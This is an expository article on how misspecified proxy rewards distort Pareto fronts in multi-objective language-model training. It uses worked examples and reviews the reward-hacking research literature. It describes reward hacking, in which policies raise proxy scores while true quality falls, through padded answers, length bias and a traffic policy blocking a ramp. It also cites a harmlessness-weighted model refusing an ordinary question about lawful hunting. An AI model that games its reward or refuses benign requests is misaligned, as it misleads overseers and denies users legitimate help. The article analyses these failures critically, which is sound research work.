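# How misspecified proxy rewards distort Pareto fronts in multi-objective model training

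## Reward models, combined rewards and the Pareto front

Developers usually build language models and image generators in two phases. Pretraining fits a network to a very large body of text or pictures. Post-training then adjusts the network so that people find its output useful. In much of post-training, the model produces a response, a scoring program rates it, and an algorithm changes the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers tend to want several qualities at once, such as answers that are helpful, harmless and short, so they train on several scores. Raising one score often lowers another. Researchers draw the best available compromises as a curve, called the Pareto front, and use it to compare training methods or choose a model.

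Each score is only a proxy for the quality the designers want. A systematic error in a score carries over to the Pareto front, which may then show a conflict between two compatible qualities, hide a real conflict, or place a poor model among the best.

### From human choices to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning uses human judgements of which answers are better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert illustrates their combined effect with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then produces unrelated fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model,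 answers in two sentences.

The model under training is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. To train it on human preferences, developers need a score for any response it might produce, but people cannot read millions of responses. Instead, annotators choose the response they prefer in each of a limited number of pairs, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

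The fitting relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model $r$ gives two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the collected pairs, where the annotator chose response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$.

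Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice, so if the responses that annotators prefer also happen to be longer, a network can lower its loss by adding points for length. Length is then a spurious feature, because the score rises with it although the designers never wanted long answers as such. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of the method.

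Some rewards need no fitting. For example, a program can count the words in a response or compare a final answer with the correct one. Such a reward can still fail to measure what its designers intended, but people can inspect its rule.

### The training objective

Reinforcement learning now raises the policy's average reward. Without a restraint it would drive the policy towards whatever text the reward model scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators ever compared. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set it out before extending it to several rewards:

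$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ produces. The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model rarely produces.

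The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, if one response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Zhou and colleagues ran experiments at both settings. The factor is the same whether the extra point came from a better argument or from a spurious feature, so when the penalty is weak, a small error in the reward model has a large effect on the policy.

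Several algorithms pursue this objective in practice. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because GRPO compares each response with the group's average reward, it doesn't need the additional network that the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains to predict rewards. However, dividing by the standard deviation means that a trivial difference in reward can push the policy as hard as a large one when nothing else varies within the group. For example, four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 receive advantages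 of about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 lead to exactly the same advantages. Lambert notes a related bias towards prompts that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. A variant of GRPO removes the division, but this weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only a few attempts succeed.

### Several rewards in one number

An algorithm of this kind needs a single reward for each response. When there are several, developers have to turn them into one number, a step called scalarisation. The standard choice is a weighted sum,

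$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y),$$

with preference weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that are never negative and add up to one. The sum takes the place of $r$ in the objective above, and the rest of the training stays the same.

The effect of a preference weight depends on the units of the rewards. If one score typically varies by ten points between responses and another by one point, equal weights give the first about ten times the influence. For experiments with preference weights, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, rescale all their rewards to run roughly from 0 to 1. This makes the ranges similar, but a point of harmlessness still need not be worth the same as a point of helpfulness. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, list sensitivity to the weights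 among the main difficulties of weighting rewards, and add that the choice of weights is often subjective.

*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists other ways to combine rewards, including multiplication, which punishes a very low score on any single objective, and a strict order of priority. Developers can also impose a constraint, for example by maximising helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. Most work on fronts still uses the weighted sum, although Zhou and colleagues name it as a limitation of their own study because people's real preferences may not be additive.

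### Dominance, the front and hypervolume

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no available policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such policies make up the Pareto front. Take four imaginary policies with average scores for helpfulness and brevity:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---:|---:|
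| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

B dominates D because it is better in both qualities. No policy dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front. The choice among them depends on how much someone cares about each quality.

The front in that definition depends on what is available. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that nobody knows the true front in a real application, since better data or a better algorithm might move it. A published front therefore shows the best that some training procedure achieved.

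To compare two fronts, researchers often reduce each to its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of score space that the front dominates, measured from a reference point. If the reference point is zero on both axes, A covers a rectangle 1 wide and 9 high, with an area of 9. B extends the region from 1 to 4 on the helpfulness axis at a height of 4, which adds 12, and C extends it from 4 to 9 at a height of 1, which adds 5. The hypervolume is 26. Removing B would reduce it to 17, while removing D would not change it.

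Hypervolume depends on the units and the reference point, so values from different experiments are not comparable. Higher values are usually better, but Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in their results. In one of their summarisation tasks, their proposed method scored 0.367, slightly worse than the 0.340 of an alternative that needs more compute.

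### Why a weighted sum can miss part of the front

If a developer picks among the four policies by a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on brevity, A scores $9 - 8w$, C scores $1 + 8w$, and B always scores 4. A beats B when $w$ is below 0.625, and C beats B when $w$ is above 0.375. Every weight falls in at least one of those ranges, so the developer never picks B, even though it is on the Pareto front.

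The reason is that B lies below the straight line from A to C on a chart, so the front curves inwards there and is not convex. The weights set the slope of a line that slides in from the upper right corner, and at any slope that line touches A or C before it reaches B. Points that such a line can touch first are called "supported". *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) states the matching result for training: maximising a weighted sum with all weights above zero yields supported Pareto-optimal policies. The paper also warns about weights of zero. If all the weight is on helpfulness, a policy with scores of 9 and 0 ties with C, so training does not favour C even though it scores one point higher on brevity.

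A developer could serve A and C at random in equal shares, which gives average scores of 5 and 5, better than B on both axes. This mixture is itself a policy, so a procedure that could reach every conceivable policy would have no dents of this sort in its front of average scores. With a network of fixed size and limited training, dents may remain. The average scores also don't show that each user gets one extreme or the other, never a moderately helpful answer of moderate length.

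### Three ways to produce a front

The most direct method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), is to pick a set of weight vectors and train a separate policy for each. This takes a lot of compute because the number of vectors grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of one tenth, two objectives give 11 vectors, three give 66 and four give 286. Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor for 11 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, trading harmlessness against helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler classification loss and cut the training time for one model in their safety task from 13.8 to 4.0 hours, but they too train a new model for every weight vector.

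Another approach saves compute by training one expert per reward and then merging the experts. Rame and colleagues start all of them from the same pretrained network and average the resulting parameters, the numbers that make up each network. For two experts with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the merged network is $(1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$, and varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives a curve of policies with no further training. This method's success is somewhat surprising, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Their explanation is that the shared starting point keeps the experts close together. In their tests with the language model LLaMA-7b, the merged policies scored above the straight line between the two experts, and their front had much the same shape as one from separate runs. They also proved that if the merged policies cover the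 front, any user whose real reward is a weighted sum of the proxies has an optimal policy among them.

Merging is weak in the middle of the curve, where no policy has trained on the intended trade-off. Gupta and colleagues found that merged specialists reached the highest scores on each single reward but gave poorer compromises than a policy trained on both rewards. They attributed this to each specialist's poor performance on the reward it never trained on.

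The third method trains one model and puts the reward weights in its prompt. In the version by Gupta and colleagues, each training step draws a random weight vector and adds a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the user's question. The policy writes two responses, and the reward models score both. A preference loss then makes the response with the higher weighted sum of scores more likely under that prompt. After training, a user moves along the front by changing the numbers in the prompt.

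The difficulty here is choosing which reward weights to train on. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights for a dialogue task, the policy collapsed into two modes, one helpful and one harmless. On a summarisation task, drawing mostly balanced weights made the policy's responses cluster around a single point. Lee and colleagues address this by shifting the weights during training towards those on which the policy currently performs worst. In their own evaluation, their single model took 8.95 hours, against 18.53 for merged experts and 101.94 for separate runs, and matched or exceeded the fronts of both on most tasks.

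### What the axes of a front measure

Most published Pareto fronts plot policies using scores from the same reward models that trained them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their own fronts rest on rewards that the compared methods were trained to optimise, "and thus liable to hack".

The problem comes from misspecification, a systematic difference between the intended objective and the proxy reward. The intended objective is the quality the designers want, whether or not anything measures it, such as that a response should not help anyone cause harm. The proxy reward is the score that stands in for it during training, such as a network's estimate of which response annotators would call more harmless. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a better result. Gao, Schulman and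 Hilton measured this effect in 2023 by treating one reward model as the truth. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while doing worse on the intended objective.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows how this can look at one end of a front. They asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, rabbits and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. That last policy would rank as the safest on a chart of harmlessness scores, yet refusing an ordinary question about a lawful pastime protects hardly anyone.

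A front measured with the training rewards is a proxy front. It shows which combinations of those rewards the policies can earn, and its hypervolume also reflects only those rewards. Zhou and colleagues scored their fronts this way in a question-answering task because evaluation by GPT models was costly. One of their baselines, best-of-$n$, samples several responses and returns the one that the reward model rates highest. They left it out of the main comparison as an "unfair oracle" because the same reward model was used to select and score the responses. Policies trained on that reward model also have this advantage, to a lesser degree.

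The alternative is to have the same policies rated by people or by held-out scorers, which are reward models or judges not used in training. This produces a re-scored front. Gupta and colleagues partly did this by using a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses from their method with those of each rival. Their method won more often in every comparison. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it covers only two weight settings and so provides little evidence about the shape of the front between them.

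Lee and colleagues also re-scored existing responses from every method with held-out reward models. Their own method stayed ahead. Another method, Rewards-in-Context, writes target reward values into the prompt and trains on examples labelled with them. It had done well under the original reward models, but its front collapsed under the new ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had probably fitted the original reward models rather than the objectives behind them.

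## How errors in a reward change the front

Suppose designers intend two objectives, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and train on a proxy for each, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A proxy may contain part of the other objective, or it may contain a spurious feature. One pair of formulas covers both errors:

$$p_1 = a_{11}r_1 + a_{12}r_2 + s_1, \qquad p_2 = a_{21}r_1 + a_{22}r_2 + s_2.$$

The coefficients $a$ are the weights of each objective in each proxy, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the points the proxies give for spurious features. With perfect proxies, $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ equal one and all other terms are zero. Real errors are rarely this simple, but even linear errors can cut off part of a front, make compatible objectives appear to conflict, or hide a real conflict.

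If a developer puts weight $w$ on $p_2$ and $1-w$ on $p_1$, training maximises $(1-w)p_1 + wp_2$. Rewriting that sum in terms of $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives the effective weights, which determine where the policy ends up.

As an example, suppose training can reach any pair of true average scores within a circle of radius 1, centred on the starting model's scores of (0, 0). The true front is then the quarter of the circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

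### Proxies that mix the objectives

Annotators who judge one quality may give some credit for the other. Let

$$p_1 = 0.8r_1 + 0.2r_2, \qquad p_2 = 0.3r_1 + 0.7r_2.$$

The training objective becomes

$$(1-w)p_1 + wp_2 = (0.8 - 0.5w)\,r_1 + (0.2 + 0.5w)\,r_2.$$

Both effective weights are positive for every $w$, so the policy that maximizes this sum lies on the true front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. With a KL penalty, the same argument shows that the maximizing policy is not dominated by any policy that stays at least as close to the starting model as it does.

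The errors narrow the range of trade-offs that training can reach and make the chosen weights misstate the actual trade-off. The effective weight on $r_1$ falls from 0.8 at $w=0$ to only 0.3 at $w=1$. The resulting policies on the circle run from (0.97, 0.24) to (0.39, 0.92), so both ends of the front are missing. Equal weights on the proxies give $r_1$ an effective weight of 0.55. A developer who wants to treat the two objectives equally would have to choose $w = 0.6$, but could not learn this from the proxy scores.

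The chart also makes the conflict look smaller than it is. Along the proxy front, $p_1$ ranges only from 0.50 to 0.82 and $p_2$ from 0.46 to 0.76, although each true objective can range from 0 to 1. Designers who knew the coefficients could undo the mixing, since $1.4p_1 - 0.4p_2 = r_1$, but standard methods search only non-negative weights.

On a curve as smooth as a circle, a small amount of mixing moves the policy only slightly, but in other cases it can change the policy a lot. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards its final goal. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal forever. Reaching the final goal would bring a large reward, but the very long stretch without reward that follows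 would lower the average.

### A proxy that penalises the other objective

Now let $p_1 = r_1$ and $p_2 = r_2 - 0.5r_1$. A harmlessness reward that pays for refusing harmless questions has roughly this form, with helpfulness as $r_1$. The training objective is

$$(1-w)p_1 + wp_2 = (1 - 1.5w)\,r_1 + w\,r_2.$$

The effective weight on $r_1$ reaches zero at $w = 2/3$ and is negative beyond that, so training then pushes $r_1$ down.

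| Weight on $p_2$ | Mixed proxies: weights on $r_1$, $r_2$ | Penalising proxy: weights on $r_1$, $r_2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.00, 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.625, 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.425, 0.575 | −0.125, 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.70 | −0.50, 1.00 |

With all the weight on $p_2$, the policy on the circle with the highest proxy score has true scores of about (−0.45, 0.89). It is worse than the starting model on $r_1$, and the policy at (0, 1) dominates it because that policy scores higher on both true rewards. It looks optimal on the proxy chart because its $p_2$ score is 1.12, compared with 1.00 for the policy at (0, 1).

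The same proxy can create a conflict between fully compatible objectives. Suppose one policy has a true score of 1 on both. With accurate proxies, the front would be that single point. With the penalising proxy, this policy scores (1, 0.5), and a policy with true scores of (0, 1) scores (0, 1). Neither proxy score dominates the other, so the chart shows a trade-off. For any $w$ above 2/3, training favours the second policy, even though its true $r_1$ is lower and its true $r_2$ is no higher.

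### A spurious feature in both proxies

A prompt might have three possible answers, X, Y and Z. X and Y are reasonable and have different strengths. Z is poor and padded, and both proxies add 0.7 to its score for its length.

| Answer | True $r_1$, $r_2$ | Proxy $p_1$, $p_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| X | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Y | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9 |
| Z | 0.3, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The true front consists of X and Y, and choosing between them involves a trade-off. Under the proxy rewards, Z dominates both, so the front shrinks to one point and the trade-off appears to vanish. With the origin as the reference point, adding Z raises the proxy front's hypervolume from 0.56 to 1.00, but a policy that always gives Z has a true hypervolume of only 0.09.

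Changing the preference weights doesn't help. If $\ell$ is 1 for a padded answer and 0 otherwise, the training objective is

$$(1-w)p_1 + wp_2 = (1-w)\,r_1 + w\,r_2 + 0.7\,\ell,$$

and the length bonus is the same for every $w$. If only $p_1$ contained the bonus, its contribution would shrink as weight moved to $p_2$. Training would choose Z for $w$ below one half and Y above it. That front would still have a bad end, but a comparison between its two ends might expose the problem.

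A smaller shared bonus distorts the front in stages. Once the bonus exceeds 0.1, X and Y no longer dominate Z, so Z appears on the proxy front. Above 0.35, Z wins at equal weights and at weights close to equal. At 0.6, Z matches X's best score on $p_1$ and Y's best score on $p_2$, and above 0.6 it wins for every weight.

A KL-penalised policy uses Z more when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model gives X and Y 49.5% of the time each and Z 1% of the time, and the developer weights the proxies equally. The exact solution gives Z 25% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 92% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. The average true score on each objective falls from 0.65 at the start to 0.56 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.33 with $\beta = 0.05$, while the average proxy score rises from 0.65 to 0.74 and 0.97.

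### When the right policy is still on the front

The lemma of Rame and colleagues, which guarantees a user an optimal policy among the merged ones, helps to separate these cases. With $R_1,\dots,R_n$ as the proxies and $\hat R$ as the user's real reward, it requires that the merged policies cover the proxy front and that

$$\hat R = \sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i, \qquad \hat\mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \hat\mu_i = 1.$$

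They say the result reduces misspecification because developers don't have to guess the user's weights before training. The argument doesn't depend on merging, so it applies to any method that covers the proxy front.

A user meets the condition if their reward, after rescaling, can be written as a weighted sum of the proxies with non-negative weights. With the penalising proxy, $r_2 = p_2 + 0.5p_1$, so any user who puts non-negative weights on $r_1$ and $r_2$ meets the condition. The front therefore contains every policy such a user could want, plus a stretch that nobody should want. With the mixed proxies, a user who cares only about $r_1$ needs a weight of −0.4 on $p_2$ and fails the condition, although a user with more balanced preferences meets it.

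With the padded answer, no such user meets the condition, because cancelling the length bonus would require weights that sum to zero and the lemma requires them to sum to one. Z ranks first under every permitted weighting of the proxies, even though it is the worst answer for every user whose reward is a weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. Rame and colleagues choose among merged policies by measuring the user's real reward on validation examples. This selection can correct misleading labels, but it cannot produce a good answer if every candidate policy gives Z.

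An additional proxy could restore the condition. If $p_3 = -\ell$ rewards brevity, then $p_1 + 0.7p_3 = r_1$, and the length bonus cancels out. Designers can do this only if they know about the spurious feature and can measure it. Rewarding short answers also causes other problems when developers combine it with a reward for correct answers.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

The examples so far use proxies with known errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. Writing $J_i(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $R_i$, they call $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

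$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $R_1$ is the proxy and $R_2$ the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. The definition is symmetric and also describes an ordinary trade-off, because any two points with different scores on a Pareto front satisfy it if the axes replace $R_1$ and $R_2$. In this sense, a hackable proxy is one that conflicts with the objective it stands for.

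They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

Even the second proxy misranks some policies if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.45, and doing nothing otherwise, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.35 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although its true reward is lower.

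Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a set of policies contains an open region, where every policy can change slightly in any direction without leaving the region, two unhackable rewards must rank all the set's policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is simplest when the robot can choose between whole plans at random. Mixtures of the best and worst plans then form a scale that covers every value in between. If a policy has different positions on this scale under the two rewards, a mixture halfway between those positions beats it under one reward and loses to it under the other. Unhackable rewards must therefore place every policy at the same position. The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain open regions.

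According to an earlier theorem, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation, do not lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line. If the true reward prefers one of them, a second reward can only prefer the same policy, which makes it equivalent, prefer the other, which makes it hackable, or treat them as equal, which makes it useless.

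A published front is a finite set for which some safe proxy exists, but the designers may not have used that proxy. Training also passes through a continuous range of policies, so almost every learned reward is hackable. This includes the mixed proxies, even though their policies never leave the true front. On the circle, moving from (1, 0) to (0.97, 0.24) raises $p_1$ from 0.80 to 0.82 and lowers $r_1$. Hackability alone doesn't distinguish this mild distortion from the padded answer.

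Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviour that training is very unlikely to discover, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which would score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. They also stress that a hackable pair of rewards may not lead to hacking in practice. One way to narrow the definition is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in a proof that compares only the optimal policy for a repaired proxy and the reference policy.

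### Objectives without a proxy

A front can leave out an important objective even when both of its axes are accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled this problem with a person who values $L$ attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but raising any attribute uses limited resources, so the robot eventually has to reduce one to increase another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

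If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and improve its score. These minimums may still be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. It concerns the set of feasible states with at least a chosen level of utility. If this set is closed and bounded for every level, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set fails the condition for some level, there is a proxy and a path along which utility keeps returning to at least that level. A sufficient condition for the theorem is that each attribute contributes separately to utility and to the constraint, its contribution to the constraint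 never falls below some positive amount, and its contribution to utility relative to its contribution to the constraint shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Their example is a recommender system whose utility is the sum of four attributes, namely advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes may add up to at most 100. When the system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The highest possible utility is 20, reached when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of 14.1.

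Suppose a developer drew a Pareto front for revenue against engagement in this system. Every point on the front would have zero diversity and well-being, because any resources spent on them could instead raise revenue or engagement. The front would be accurate for the two measured attributes, but a dominated point inside it could still be the best state overall.

The theorem applies to unlimited optimisation, but a KL penalty or a short training run may stop it while utility is still rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relax their assumptions and show that a suitable proxy tracks true utility exactly if the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. They show that each small step can improve utility if a person can keep replacing the proxy with one for the attributes that currently matter most, and if the robot sacrifices an omitted attribute only to benefit a measured one.

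### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic test of how training exploits such errors. They used simulators rather than language models and sorted their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly. An ontological error uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as highways but not local streets.

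They trained policies of different sizes on nine proxies and checked whether the true reward fell as the policies became larger, and whether any drop was sudden.

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
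| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for health costs | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Added penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
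| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the result depends on how one increases optimization pressure. With the misweighted Riverraid proxy, longer training lowered the true reward, but using larger policies did not.

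An error in a reward can cause a sudden change in behavior, as happened with the speed proxy. Small policies let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations, so the average commute grew longer.

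Wrong weights matter less on a Pareto front than in these tests. Pan and colleagues used one true reward with fixed weights, so any other weighting counted as a mistake. On a front, a policy trained with the wrong weights is still a valid trade-off between the objectives, though its label is misleading, as with the mixed proxies. A proxy with the wrong concept or scope can take the policy off the true front.

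### Correlation with the true reward

Such failures can occur even when the proxy is closely related to the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy and found it strongly positive in most cases, even where the true reward had fallen.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They consider unhackability too restrictive for the proxies people use. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. For instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes in normal human driving, but a policy can learn to block the ramp,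 which raises average speed and lengthens commutes.

The padded answer fits this definition well. With the starting probabilities above, the correlation between each proxy and its intended objective is 0.96, because they differ only on Z, which appears once in a hundred answers. At $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy already has a lower true score than the starting model, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it almost always gives Z. A high correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is accurate on the outputs that training will favour.

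Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for leaving the base policy's usual behaviour can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. They show that the correlation places no constraint on the true reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so that reward could be arbitrarily low.

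### Errors among the best responses

If every proxy has errors, developers need to know which ones to fix first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived an answer for a single reward with a KL penalty. They rescale true quality so that the starting model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a function $f$ turn each true quality into a proxy reward with the same even spread. The expected true quality after training is then

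$$\int_0^1 \omega(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad \omega(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv},$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of a response with proxy reward $u$, and $\omega(u)$ is its weight in the average. The weight grows exponentially with $u$, so responses near the top count for far more. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of proxy rewards receives 63% of the total weight, and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

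A perfect proxy at this setting would raise average true quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A proxy that ranks the worst half of responses in exactly the reverse order would still raise it to about 0.90, but one that reverses the best half instead would raise it only to 0.60. The policy moves the same KL distance from its starting point in all three cases, so the loss can't be detected from that distance.

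The formula assumes that proxy reward depends only on true quality. A length bonus breaks this assumption because it gives different scores to equally good answers of different lengths. The exponential weighting still applies to the bonus, and a padded answer with an inflated score falls in the region where errors do the most damage.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. They had GPT-4.1 refine the rubrics by comparing pairs of responses, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of the model was 22.4% when the rubrics were refined with one pair of good responses, 26.5% with one pair of excellent responses, and 34.4% with four diverse pairs of excellent responses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these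 head-to-head comparisons, which favours policies that match its preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.291 with the good pair to 0.316 with the excellent pair and 0.351 with the four diverse pairs.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors hardly affect training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied the path that a policy takes during training rather than its final optimum. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines a response's probability changes at a rate of

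$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An error on a response whose proxy reward stays below the average is usually harmless, since training moves away from that response anyway. An error on a very rare response has little effect because the rate is proportional to its probability.

This last result is compatible with the padded answer starting at 1% and taking over, because the outcome depends on how long training runs. In the theorem, the initial probability below which an answer is safely rare shrinks exponentially with training time. A policy trained briefly may never find the padded answer, but one that reaches the exact optimum under a weak penalty will give it most of the time.

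An error in the reward can help training when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The formula pushes the mediocre response up about 18 times as fast as the best one, and the policy can stay on the mediocre response for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, training moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large. For the same reason, a moderately inflated score for a common bad response is harmful, even if the best response still scores higher.

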